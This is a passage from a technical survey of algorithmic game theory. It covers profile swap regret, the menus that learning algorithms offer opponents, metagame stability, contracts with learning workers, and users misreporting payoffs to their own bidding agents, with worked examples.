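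Profile swap regret, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced, lies between the two and is exactly the right condition. It divides up the average of the whole game instead of each round. Write the learner's strategy in round $t$ as a list of numbers $x_t$, such as its probability of each bid at each value, and the optimizer's as $y_t$. The table $x_t \otimes y_t$ contains the product of every number in the first list with every number in the second. The average of these tables,

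$$\sigma_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \otimes y_t ,$$

is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs. We now look for a set of imaginary situations, each with a fixed pair of strategies $(x_{(k)}, y_{(k)})$ and a weight $\lambda_k$, that has the same average table. In each situation, the learner falls short of its best response by some amount. Profile swap regret is the smallest average shortfall that any such set can achieve, multiplied by the number of rounds:

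$$\text{profile swap regret} = T \min \sum_k \lambda_k \Bigl[\max_{x} u(x, y_{(k)}) - u(x_{(k)}, y_{(k)})\Bigr],$$

where $u$ is the learner's payoff and the minimum is over all sets of situations with average table $\sigma_T$. In an ordinary game, grouping the rounds by the learner's action gives the best set, and the formula reduces to swap regret.

If profile swap regret is zero, the game was equivalent on average to a mixture of situations in which the optimizer committed to a fixed strategy and the learner best-responded. The optimizer earns at most its Stackelberg value in each situation, so it earns at most that value overall. If profile swap regret per round stays above zero, the separating plane again gives payoffs for which the optimizer gains by steering the learner.

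In the first auction scheme, the buyer's value was 1/2 in about 100 of the last 400 rounds. Imitating the value-1/4 copy would have saved the buyer 1/2 in each of those rounds, or about 50 in total. This revision counts towards linear swap regret, which is never larger than profile swap regret, so the buyer's profile swap regret is at least about 50, even though its swap regret at each separate value is zero.

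### Hard to measure but possible to minimise

Calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this through the Stackelberg value. The average tables with zero profile swap regret form a convex set, and the optimizer's highest payoff within that set is its Stackelberg value. By standard results in convex optimisation, an efficient way to measure a record's distance from the set would also give an efficient way to find that payoff. But Mansour and colleagues proved that even approximating the Stackelberg value closely is NP-hard in games with private information. For an ordinary two-player payoff table, an optimizer can compute the value in polynomial time, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes.

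A learner can keep profile swap regret low without calculating it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' algorithm uses tests that each assign a score to every pair of strategies. A valid test never gives a positive score to a pair in which the learner best-responds. The learner needs its average score to be close to zero or below on every valid test, but checking whether a test is valid is hard. In each round, the algorithm takes a candidate from a larger and simpler collection of tests and solves a zero-sum game in which the learner wants a low score and the optimizer wants a high one.

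1. The learner has a strategy that scores at most zero whatever the optimizer does. It plays that strategy, whether or not the test is valid.
2. The optimizer has a strategy $y$ against which everything the learner could do scores above zero. The learner then computes its best response to $y$. A valid test would not give this pair a positive score, so the algorithm discards the candidate, along with every other test that gives the pair a positive score, and tries again.

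The algorithm only has to find best responses to particular strategies, which is easy, and never has to find the best strategy to commit to. If $d_L$ and $d_O$ are the lengths of the two players' lists of numbers, the optimizer's advantage per round is at most of order $\sqrt{d_L d_O/T}$, and each round takes polynomial time to compute. The simpler algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues, described earlier, also keeps profile swap regret low.

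These algorithms require the learner to see the optimizer's strategy after each round. A learner that sees only what its own strategies would have earned cannot tell apart optimizer actions that affect its payoffs in the same way. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a learner must minimise polytope swap regret to be safe in every game.

### Several learners, and limited budgets

The guarantee is for one learner facing one optimizer. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that an optimizer may be able to steer a group of learners even if each has no swap regret.

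For example, suppose the optimizer chooses A or B, and two learners each earn 1 for matching its choice and 0 otherwise. When the first learner plays A and the second plays B, the optimizer earns 1 if it played A and loses 1 if it played B; otherwise it earns 0. An optimizer with a fixed strategy can profit only by favouring A, but then the second learner also switches to A, so the optimizer's long-run average payoff is 0.

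Now suppose the optimizer plays B for 500 rounds and then A for 500. The first learner uses an algorithm that adapts within a few rounds, and the second uses exponential weights. Both soon play B. After the change, the first learner switches to A, while the second stays with B until nearly the end because B's total is still higher. The optimizer earns close to 500. Neither learner has much swap regret, since the first matched the optimizer in almost every round and the second matched it in half the rounds, the same as either fixed action would have.

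Collina and colleagues give algorithms that protect the learners jointly if all of them take part, and that still keep each learner's swap regret low if others drop out. But the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves in every round. They prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general, because an efficient set of algorithms with no external regret and joint protection would give an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria.

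A learner with a budget can be protected from steering even when low regret can't be guaranteed. An advertiser with a fixed amount to spend over a month can't know whether to spend it now or save it for better opportunities, and no algorithm can guarantee it low external regret, let alone low swap regret. Fikioris and colleagues nevertheless give an efficient algorithm that limits the optimizer to the equivalent of its Stackelberg value in games with budgets, plus a total excess of order $\sqrt{T}$. The algorithm forecasts the payoffs and costs of the learner's actions and best-responds within the budget. To prevent steering, the forecasts have to be right on average over the rounds in which they lead to the same response. That condition would also ensure low regret if there were no budget, but a learner with a budget can satisfy it and still do badly against an opponent that never changes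 its strategy, because the learner may never discover that an action it considers too expensive is affordable on average. The algorithm therefore includes a second calibration condition, which keeps regret low whenever the opponent's strategy stays fixed for long stretches.

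## What an agent offers its opponent by committing to an algorithm

Low swap regret limits what an opponent can gain by steering the learner, but the learner cares about its own gains. To compare algorithms by what they gain for the learner, *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) treats choosing an algorithm as a commitment, in which the learner fixes in advance how it will respond to anything its opponent does. The opponent, called the optimizer, works out the long-run result of every plan available to it and carries out the one whose result it likes best. The set of results it can choose from is the algorithm's menu.

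This model suits a company that has to publish its algorithm and then deal with many customers or suppliers whose aims it doesn't know.

### What a menu contains

Each item on a menu is an outcome, meaning the average joint play $\sigma_T$ from the previous two sections. This table of frequencies is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs and the learner's regret. The menu for $T$ rounds consists of the outcomes of all sequences $y_1,\dots,y_T$ of the optimizer's mixed strategies, and all mixtures of those outcomes, since the optimizer can choose between plans at random. The algorithm's menu is the limit of these sets as $T$ grows.

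In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on equilibrium, simple algorithms have the following menus. The last column gives the average payoffs, with the learner's first, when the optimizer has the usual payoffs.

| Learner's algorithm | Outcomes on the menu | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Any in which the learner always defects | 1, 1 |
| Toss a fair coin every round | Any in which the learner cooperates half the time, independently of the optimizer | 0.5, 3 |
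| Alternate | Any in which the learner cooperates half the time | 0.5, 3 |
| Cooperate until the optimizer defects, then always defect (grim trigger) | Mixtures of mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and the learner defecting against a cooperator | 3, 3 |

Alternating gives a larger menu than tossing a coin because the optimizer can predict the learner's next move. An optimizer trying to match the learner's action could succeed in every round if the learner alternates, but in only half the rounds if it tosses a coin. Under grim trigger, the optimizer can defect once against a cooperating learner, but a single round doesn't affect the long-run average.

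### Which menus are possible

The learner would like to offer only the outcome in which it defects and the optimizer cooperates, which gives it a payoff of 5, but it cannot, because the optimizer is free to defect. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the optimizer's freedom to choose its own strategy is the only restriction on the menus a learner can offer. A closed convex set $M$ of outcomes is the menu of some algorithm exactly when, for every mixed strategy $y$ of the optimizer, the learner has a mixed strategy $x$ such that $M$ contains $x \otimes y$, the outcome of playing $x$ against $y$ in every round.

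The condition is necessary because the optimizer can play $y$ in every round, and the outcome is then $y$ combined with the learner's average strategy. It is less obvious that the condition is sufficient, since the learner has to choose $x$ before it sees $y$. This part follows from the approachability theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956. Suppose the outcome so far, $\sigma$, lies outside $M$, and let $m$ be the nearest point of $M$. The learner looks for a strategy $x$ such that, for every $y$,

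$$(x \otimes y - m)\cdot(\sigma - m) \;\le\; 0 .$$

The plane through $m$ perpendicular to $\sigma - m$ has all of $M$ on one side and $\sigma$ on the other. For any $y$, some $x$ puts $x \otimes y$ in $M$ and so satisfies the inequality. By the minimax theorem, a single $x$ then satisfies it for every $y$. If the learner plays this $x$, the next round cannot push the average further in the direction $\sigma - m$. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, the distance from $M$ then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

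This algorithm keeps the outcome close to $M$, but the optimizer may not be able to reach every point of $M$ against it. The learner can make the remaining points reachable by cooperating. The optimizer uses a few opening rounds to signal which outcome in $M$ it wants, and both players then follow a schedule that leads there without leaving $M$. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner switches to Blackwell's method for the rest of the game. The average outcomes before and after the switch are both in or near $M$, so the overall average is too. Any closed convex set containing a menu is therefore also a menu, but a learner can remove outcomes from its menu only if the condition still holds.

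Collina and colleagues show that the condition does not carry over to several learners who randomise independently. Two learners who both play action 1 in even rounds and action 2 in odd rounds produce a correlated average that no pair of independent strategies gives in a single round. A set may therefore be approachable even though the learners have no single-round response that lands in it, so the condition is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because independent strategies do not form a convex set and the minimax step can fail. It still works to require directly that, for every half-space containing the set, the learners have independent strategies that keep the outcome in that half-space whatever the optimizer does.

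### One menu for every no-swap-regret algorithm

As in the previous section, an outcome without swap regret is a mixture of pairs, each consisting of an optimizer strategy $y$ and a best response to it. Conversely, any such mixture has no swap regret. We call the set of these mixtures the no-swap-regret menu. It contains the menu of every no-swap-regret algorithm.

The no-swap-regret menu in turn lies inside the menu of every algorithm with no external regret. If the optimizer plays $y$ in every round and the learner has only one best response, the learner must play it in nearly all rounds, or its external regret would grow. The pair of $y and that response is therefore on the menu. If there are several best responses, the optimizer can change $y$ slightly to make any one of them the only best response. Since the change can be as small as we like and a menu includes the limits of its outcomes,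 $y$ paired with any of its best responses is on the menu too.

The last step requires that every action that is ever a best response is the only best response to some strategy. This fails only for exceptional payoff tables, such as one in which two of the learner's actions always give the same payoff. Otherwise, every no-swap-regret algorithm has the same menu. Blum and Mansour's reduction and the copies that learn at different speeds work very differently and may need vastly different numbers of rounds, but they give an optimizer the same choices in the long run.

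No algorithm can have a menu strictly smaller than the no-swap-regret menu and contained in it. Any algorithm whose menu lies inside the no-swap-regret menu has no swap regret, so its menu is the whole no-swap-regret menu. A stricter regret condition therefore cannot remove any more outcomes for a learner in an ordinary two-player game.

An agent that minimises only external regret can offer its opponent outcomes that a no-swap-regret agent cannot. The steering game in the previous section ended in an outcome with no external regret but a swap regret of 0.45 per round. This outcome is on the menu of exponential weights but not on the no-swap-regret menu.

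The smaller menu also makes the optimizer's decision easier. The optimizer's best option pairs a fixed strategy with the learner's best response, and it can find this pair by solving one linear programme for each of the learner's actions. Against other learners, the best plan may pass through states that no fixed strategy would reach, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that finding such a plan can be computationally hard. Collina and colleagues regard simplicity as a benefit to the learners too. Sellers on a marketplace may not know how its owner makes money, so they can hardly predict an elaborate plan. If the owner has no reason to change its strategy, they face the same problem every day.

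### When one algorithm dominates another

Suppose the learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much in the long run against every possible optimizer, and more against some. Under this definition, the optimizer breaks ties in the learner's favour. The comparison is the same if the learner faces a mixed population of optimizers instead of just one.

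For most pairs of algorithms, neither does better against every opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is a no-swap-regret algorithm. Against an opponent with the usual payoffs, it earns 1 and grim trigger earns 3. The order reverses against an opponent that values mutual cooperation at 2, cooperating with a defector at 1 and mutual defection at 0. This opponent cooperates with both algorithms, so grim trigger earns 3 and always defecting earns 5.

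Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm. In their later work on profile swap regret, they state the stronger result that for any algorithm whose swap regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, there is an optimizer against which a no-swap-regret algorithm earns strictly more. They extend this to games in which strategies are plans, with profile swap regret in place of swap regret.

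Exponential weights has no such protection. It is a follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm, which means it chooses the mixed strategy with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. In large classes of games, other algorithms dominate every follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm whose penalty is strongly convex.

### Why the worst outcomes decide

The reason is clearest in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss -1 and a tie 0. Suppose a learner's menu contains every outcome without external regret. In one such outcome, the players tie every round and use the three actions equally often. The learner averages 0, as it would have with any fixed action. But it could have won every round by replacing Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock.

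An optimizer that earns 1 from a tie and 0 otherwise will choose the outcome in which the players always tie. If the learner offered only the no-swap-regret menu, the optimizer would do best by playing Paper with probability 2/3 and Rock with probability 1/3. Paper would then be a best response for the learner, the players would tie two thirds of the time, and the learner would average 1/3. Removing the outcome with constant ties therefore improves the learner's result.

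The general argument starts from the learner's minimax value, the lowest average payoff an opponent can hold it to (0 in rock-paper-scissors). This value is also the learner's lowest payoff on the menu of any algorithm with no external regret.

Suppose such a menu is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners, and one corner gives the learner only its minimax value but has positive swap regret. The learner can delete that corner and keep the others. The remaining set is a valid menu because it still contains the no-swap-regret menu. Optimizers that preferred another corner choose as before. Those that preferred the deleted corner must choose something else, which cannot be worse for the learner because the deleted corner was among its worst outcomes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the learner does strictly better against some optimizer, so the new menu dominates the old one.

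If the menu's worst outcomes for the learner are exactly those of the no-swap-regret menu, no deletion of this kind is possible. To show that no other menu dominates it either, the proof compares menus with the same worst and best outcomes for the learner. We can plot every outcome with the learner's payoff on the horizontal axis and some other payoff on the vertical axis. Each menu becomes a flat shape, and where the shapes differ we can compare their upper edges, which are curves with the same endpoints. An optimizer whose payoff is a weighted sum of the two axes picks the point where the edge has a particular slope. Because the curves start and finish at the same heights, neither can be steeper than the other everywhere. So for some slope the first menu's point lies further to the right, which is better for the learner, and for another slope the second menu's point does.

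The proof for exponential weights uses a game in which the learner has three actions and the optimizer has two. The learner's payoffs are as follows.

| Learner's action | Optimizer plays N | Optimizer plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | -1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | -1/2 | 1/2 |

The learner's minimax value is 0, because it can guarantee 0 by playing A and the optimizer can hold it to 0 by playing N. Suppose the optimizer plays Y very slightly more than two thirds of the time for 600 rounds, then N for the next 600. Exponential weights mostly plays C in the first half and earns about 100. In the second half it mostly plays B, which has the highest cumulative payoff until the end, and loses about 100. It averages 0, as it would by always playing A. Playing A whenever it played B would have avoided the loss of 100, or 1/12 per round. This outcome, one of the worst for the learner, is therefore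 in the menu of exponential weights but not in the no-swap-regret menu.

The proof requires the menu to be a polytope, which it establishes only for this payoff table and tables sufficiently close to it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conjecture that the result holds whatever the menu's shape. In many cases the algorithm that dominates exponential weights is not a no-swap-regret algorithm, so switching from exponential weights to a no-swap-regret algorithm may still lower the learner's payoff against some opponents. The dominating algorithm also uses the learner's payoff table to decide which outcomes to delete, while exponential weights needs only the payoffs observed after each round. Whether an algorithm with the same limited information can dominate exponential weights is an open question. No-swap-regret algorithms that work with this information remain undominated.

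### Larger menus that pay better

Being undominated is a weak property. If a learner starts from the no-swap-regret menu and adds any outcomes that have no external regret and give it more than its minimax value, the resulting menu is still undominated. There are infinitely many such menus. Some undominated algorithms even have high external regret. One example is always playing the action from the learner's best possible outcome. In Chicken, this means daring in every round, which gets 7 against an opponent that prefers to swerve and 0 against one that wants a crash.

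Larger menus can help both players. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) give a game where this happens in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*. The learner's payoff comes first, and we set a small constant in their example to 0.1.

| Learner's action | Optimizer plays R | Optimizer plays S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| B | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| C | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

The optimizer would like the learner to play C against R, but B always gives the learner a higher payoff than C. A no-swap-regret learner therefore stops playing C, and the optimizer's best option is to play S, to which the learner responds with A. The learner gets 3 and the optimizer gets 1.

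Suppose the learner adds one outcome to its menu, in which the players alternate between C against R and A against S. The learner averages 5 and the optimizer 2, so the optimizer chooses this outcome. It has no external regret, because the best fixed action, B, would have averaged 4.6. Its swap regret is only 0.05 per round, which the learner would have gained by playing B whenever it played C. If the learner instead requires zero swap regret, it earns 2 less per round.

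### Choosing a menu when the learner has beliefs about its opponent

The added outcome worked because the learner knew what the optimizer wanted, but usually a learner has only beliefs about this. The 2025 paper models the optimizer as one of $k$ types, where type $i$ has probability $\alpha_i$ and its own payoff table, and studies which algorithm earns the learner the most on average.

A search through all algorithms would be hopeless, but the learner only needs to decide which outcome $\sigma_i$ each type should choose. If it also insists on no external regret, the outcomes have to meet three conditions:

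- each $\sigma_i$ has no external regret for the learner,
- no type prefers another type's outcome to its own,
- each type gets at least its Stackelberg value from its own outcome.

The third condition is needed because every menu without external regret contains the no-swap-regret menu, which always lets each type get its Stackelberg value. All three conditions are linear, so the learner can maximise its expected payoff $\sum_i \alpha_i\,u_L(\sigma_i)$ by solving a linear programme in polynomial time. Its algorithm then offers the resulting outcomes $\sigma_i$ and switches to any no-swap-regret algorithm if the optimizer departs from the agreed schedule. The learner has no external regret even if its beliefs about the optimizer are wrong.

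In the game above, with a single known type, the best menu gives the optimizer less than the alternating one does. The programme's solution is a cycle of 28 rounds, with B against R in 18, C against R in 9 and A against S in 1. The learner averages about 6.9 and the optimizer exactly 1, its Stackelberg value. An optimizer with these payoffs is indifferent between this cycle and always playing S, so in practice the learner would have to offer it slightly more.

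This problem is surprisingly easy to solve, given that the corresponding problem for a single round, choosing the best mixed strategy to commit to against an opponent of uncertain type, is NP-hard. It is easy because the learner has a known fallback, the no-swap-regret menu. Without the requirement of no external regret, the learner might earn more, but that menu may then offer some type an outcome it prefers to the one intended for it. The learner must then find another fallback that no type prefers to its intended outcome, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a method that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best average payoff, but its running time is polynomial only if either the number of types or the size of the game is fixed.

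A learner that wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type, instead of its average payoff, can avoid this difficulty. It begins with a very high target payoff $V$ and finds, for each type, the outcome that type likes best among those that pay the learner at least $V$. It then tries to stop every type from earning more than that outcome gives it. In each round it

1. uses exponential weights to put more weight on the types whose payoffs have been running above their limits,
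2. looks for a mixed strategy that keeps the weighted excess at zero or below whatever the optimizer does, and plays it,
3. lowers $V$ by $\epsilon$ and starts again if there is no such strategy.

Each round takes polynomial time, and the learner's long-run payoff against every type is within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case payoff that any algorithm can achieve. The learner does not need to calculate that best payoff. It abandons a target only when the optimizer's play leads to a round in which no suitable strategy exists, so an optimizer that cannot work out how to cause this may have to accept an outcome that gives the learner a higher payoff.

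## Whether agents would choose swap regret minimisation for themselves

In the previous section's example of a larger menu, a learner that insisted on zero swap regret earned 3 per round when it could have earned 5. Only the learner chose an algorithm there, and its opponent picked the best plan against it. When both players choose algorithms, an agent that can bind itself to any algorithm needs a reason to pick one that minimises swap regret. If this choice gives the highest payoff in some games, it is unclear why anyone would have to require it.

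### The metagame

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli treat the choice of algorithm as a move in a larger game, called the metagame. Before the first round, each player announces an algorithm and commits to it. The two algorithms then play the stage game for all $T$ rounds, and each player receives its total payoff from those rounds. We can call a pair of algorithms stable if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching to another algorithm while the other player keeps its own.

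Results from earlier sections nearly settle when two no-swap-regret algorithms form a stable pair. While both players use such algorithms, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. If one player switches, the most it can earn in the long run is its Stackelberg value, and it can earn that much by repeating its Stackelberg strategy. The pair is therefore stable only if both players already get their Stackelberg values. For every correlated equilibrium, some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms leads to it, in the same way as the drivers' timetable in Chicken. Brown and colleagues conclude that

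- some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable if and only if at least one correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values,
- every such pair is stable if and only if all correlated equilibria do.

They assume that any action that is ever a best response is the only best response to some strategy. Linear programmes can check both conditions in polynomial time. The table applies them to games from earlier sections.

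| Game | Payoffs in correlated equilibria | Stackelberg values | Stable pairs of no-swap-regret algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | 1 each | All |
| Rock-paper-scissors with ties worth 0 | 0 each | 0 each | All |
| Stag Hunt | Between 0.5 and 1 each | 1 each | Those that reach the better equilibrium |
| Chicken | At most 10.5 for both together | 7 each | None |

A stable pair is not necessarily a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair is stable because no algorithm can earn more than 1 per round against an opponent that will end up defecting whatever happens.

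### Why stability is rare without a pure equilibrium

Brown and colleagues prove that in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises), no pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable. "Almost all" means that if we add a small random number to every payoff, the statement holds with probability 1.

The proof starts from the fact that, in almost all games, each player has only one Stackelberg outcome, in which the other player responds with a single action. Suppose some correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values. We can sort its outcomes by the row player's action. For each row action $a_i$, let $\lambda_i$ be its probability and $\beta_i$ the column player's mixed strategy when the row player uses it. Since this is a correlated equilibrium, $a_i$ is a best response to $\beta_i$. The column player could have committed to $\beta_i$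 and received that response, so

$$u_C(a_i,\beta_i) \le V_C \quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $u_C$ is the column player's payoff and $V_C$ its Stackelberg value. The average of these payoffs, weighted by $\lambda_i$, equals $V_C$, so each of them must equal $V_C$. But only one outcome gives the column player that much, so the row player always uses the same action. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the column player also uses only one action. The correlated equilibrium is then a single pair of actions, which makes it a pure Nash equilibrium.

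A pure equilibrium is not enough for stability. Chicken has two pure equilibria, but each gives 7 to only one driver, and no correlated equilibrium gives 7 to both.

Zero-sum games are an important exception to the theorem. Committing first gives a player no advantage in these games, so the Stackelberg values equal the equilibrium payoffs and every pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable, even in games like rock-paper-scissors that have no pure equilibrium. The theorem excludes them because almost any small change to the payoffs makes a game no longer zero-sum. But after such a change, the incentive to switch that the theorem establishes is still small. If the two players' payoffs always add up to within 0.01 of zero, neither can gain more than 0.02 per round by committing first.

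### An inspection game

The incentive is large in the following game. An inspector decides whether to check a worker, and the worker decides whether to comply with a rule. The inspector's payoff is listed first.

| | Worker complies | Worker shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 2, 0 | 1, -2 |
| Do not inspect | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

The game has no pure equilibrium. If the worker complies, the inspector prefers not to inspect, but then the worker prefers to shirk. The inspector then prefers to inspect, and the worker goes back to complying.

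It also has only one correlated equilibrium. Write $\sigma(I,C)$ for the probability that the inspector inspects and the worker complies, and likewise for the other outcomes, with $N$ for not inspecting and $S$ for shirking. Each player has two actions and must not gain by replacing either of them, which gives four conditions. Together they form a closed chain:

$$\sigma(N,C) \ge \sigma(N,S) \ge 2\,\sigma(I,S) \ge 2\,\sigma(I,C) \ge \sigma(N,C).$$

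The chain begins and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. The inspector therefore inspects a third of the time, and the worker independently complies half the time. If both players are no-swap-regret learners, the inspector's average payoff is 1.5 and the worker's is 0. Because each player has only two actions, learners that minimise only external regret get the same averages.

Suppose the inspector ignores its regret and inspects at random slightly more than a third of the time. The worker's expected payoff from shirking is then just below 0, so a worker that learns will come to comply. The inspector averages almost $\tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac23 \times 3 = \tfrac83$, or about 2.67, while the worker still gets about 0. The inspector's swap regret is about 1/3 per round, because it would gain 1 by not inspecting a complying worker in the roughly one third of rounds when it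 inspects. Requiring low swap regret would therefore rule out the behaviour that earns the inspector the extra 1.17.

The worker would also gain by leading. If it complies slightly more than half the time, a learning inspector stops inspecting. The worker then shirks almost half the time without being caught and averages a payoff of nearly 0.5, while the inspector still gets about 1.5. The next table shows the long-run average payoffs when each player either leads in this way or follows by using a no-swap-regret algorithm.

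| | Worker leads | Worker follows |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector leads | 1.5, 0 | 2.67, 0 |
| Inspector follows | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0 |

Each player gains only if it leads and the other follows. If both lead, they produce almost the same mixture of outcomes as if both followed. Neither player loses anything in the long run by following a leader, so an agent could well choose a no-swap-regret algorithm if its opponent had already committed to lead. But neither player would choose one if it expected its opponent to choose one too.

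### Weaker guarantees that pay more

To find a Stackelberg strategy, a player needs its opponent's payoffs, which it may not know. Brown and colleagues therefore ask whether a player can gain just by relaxing its regret guarantee. They give a game in which the column player always uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, and the row player does at least as well by minimising only external regret as by minimising swap regret.

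| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the row player also has no swap regret, the column player ends up always choosing column 1, and the row player gets 0. But suppose the column player chooses column 2 in half the rounds and column 3 in the other half. The row player chooses row 2 in two thirds of the column 2 rounds and row 1 in two thirds of the column 3 rounds, and row 3 in the rest. The column player has no swap regret, because each column it chooses is a best response to the mix of rows played in those rounds.

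The row player averages a payoff of 1 in this arrangement. Always playing row 1 or always playing row 3 would also have averaged 1, so the row player has no external regret. But it has a swap regret of 1/3 per round, because it plays row 2 against column 2 when row 3 would have given it 1 more. If it corrected this mistake, the column player would change its behaviour in response, and the row player would eventually lose its whole payoff.

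The row player can never earn less than 0 in this game, so relaxing its guarantee cannot leave it worse off. It may not gain anything either, because algorithms with no external regret can also lead to the outcome in which it gets 0. The game shows that a stronger guarantee can hurt a player facing a learning opponent, but not that every weaker algorithm will reach the better outcome.

### Contracts that favour a manipulable worker

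A learner can also benefit from being manipulable. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and so pays only for success. In their main example, success is worth 1 to the employer. High effort costs the worker 1/2 and always succeeds, medium effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and no effort costs nothing and always fails.

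An employer who offers the same pay every round earns at most 1/3 per round, whether it pays 1/3 for a success, which is just enough for medium effort, or 2/3, which is just enough for high effort. Against a worker with a mean-based algorithm, it can instead pay slightly more than 2/3 for a success in the first half of the game and nothing afterwards. The worker starts with high effort and earns about 1/6 per round. When the pay stops, the total payoff for high effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for medium effort by only 1/6, so the worker switches to medium effort. It continues without pay because the total for medium effort stays above zero until the end. Over the whole game, the employer averages 5/12 per round and the worker averages 0.

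Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that whenever the employer varies only the payment per success, some free-fall contract is the employer's best plan against a mean-based worker. The worker gains nothing in their example, but can gain if there is an extra level of effort. Suppose the options are as follows.

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
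| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.51 | 1 |

The lowest payments per success that induce low, medium and high effort are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.75, which leave the employer with 0.27, 0.24 and 0.25 per round, respectively. The employer's best fixed contract therefore pays 0.1 per success, and the worker's payoff is 0. A no-swap-regret worker can expect no more than that, because the employer cannot gain by changing the contract over time.

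Against a mean-based worker, the employer does best over 1,000 rounds by paying 0.75 for the first 800 and nothing for the last 200. The worker earns 0.24 in each of the first 800 rounds, or 192 in total. It keeps making medium effort in the last 200 because low effort's total payoff catches up only in the last round. The worker loses 42 from this unpaid effort, an amount equal to its total swap regret, and ends with 150 instead of 0. The employer gets 320 instead of 270.

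Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases make up a positive share of all contract problems, and that both sides' relative gains over the best fixed contract can be arbitrarily large. In the auctions described earlier, by contrast, a seller could take a mean-based buyer's entire surplus.

But the employer has to know when the relationship will end. If it ended at round 800, the employer would have averaged 0.25, less than under the best fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues show that, for any given percentage advantage, no contract can guarantee that advantage at every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough. An employer unsure of the end date therefore has less reason to offer the generous first phase that benefits the worker.

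A mean-based algorithm is also not the worker's best possible commitment. If the worker could commit to any strategy, it could refuse to make an effort unless the employer paid almost 1 per success, and then earn close to 0.49 per round with high effort. In the contract example, a manipulable learner can therefore earn more than a no-swap-regret learner, but a worker that can commit first earns more than either.

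### Users who mislead their own agents

Advertisers often enter their goals into a program that bids for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each have a regret-minimising agent and decide what payoffs to report to it. A user's report also affects how the other agents play, so telling the truth may not be best for the user, even though the agent does its best for its user given the other agents' play.

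The game used in the first section to explain Stackelberg values illustrates this. The first player gets 2 without commitment but could get 3.5 by committing to toss a fair coin between Up and Down. An honest regret-minimising agent never does this, because Up always gives it a higher payoff than Down.

Kolumbus and Nisan analyse a game with the same incentives. Suppose the first user tells its agent that the user's payoff from Down and Left is 5, when it is really 1. In the equilibrium of the falsely reported game, the first agent plays Down half the time, and the second plays Left only a quarter of the time. The first user's true average payoff rises to 3, and bigger lies bring it close to 3.5. The second user can then also mislead its own agent by understating how much better Right is than Left when the first player chooses Down. In Kolumbus and Nisan's version, both users end up better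 off than if both had been honest.

They prove more generally that a user with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, gains by misreporting whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest equilibrium and it has enough freedom in what it reports. An agent may therefore have no swap regret under the payoffs it was given but high swap regret under its user's true payoffs. Even if every user is given a no-swap-regret agent, users may not let it minimise their true swap regret.

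Misreporting can also leave everyone who does it worse off. In another of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their combined output. With honest reports, each firm's agent learns to produce 1/6, the price is 2/3 and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4, the other firm's agent cuts back to 1/8, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031. But both firms have this incentive. In equilibrium each reports a cost of 2/5 and produces 1/5, the price falls to 3/5 and each earns only 1/50, or 0.02.

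Regret-minimising agents can reverse the usual advice about honesty in auctions. In a companion study, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users prefer to report their true values to these agents in first-price auctions, where bidders normally have reason to bid below their true values. They also found that users gain by misreporting in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is normally optimal.

### Where following is a stable choice

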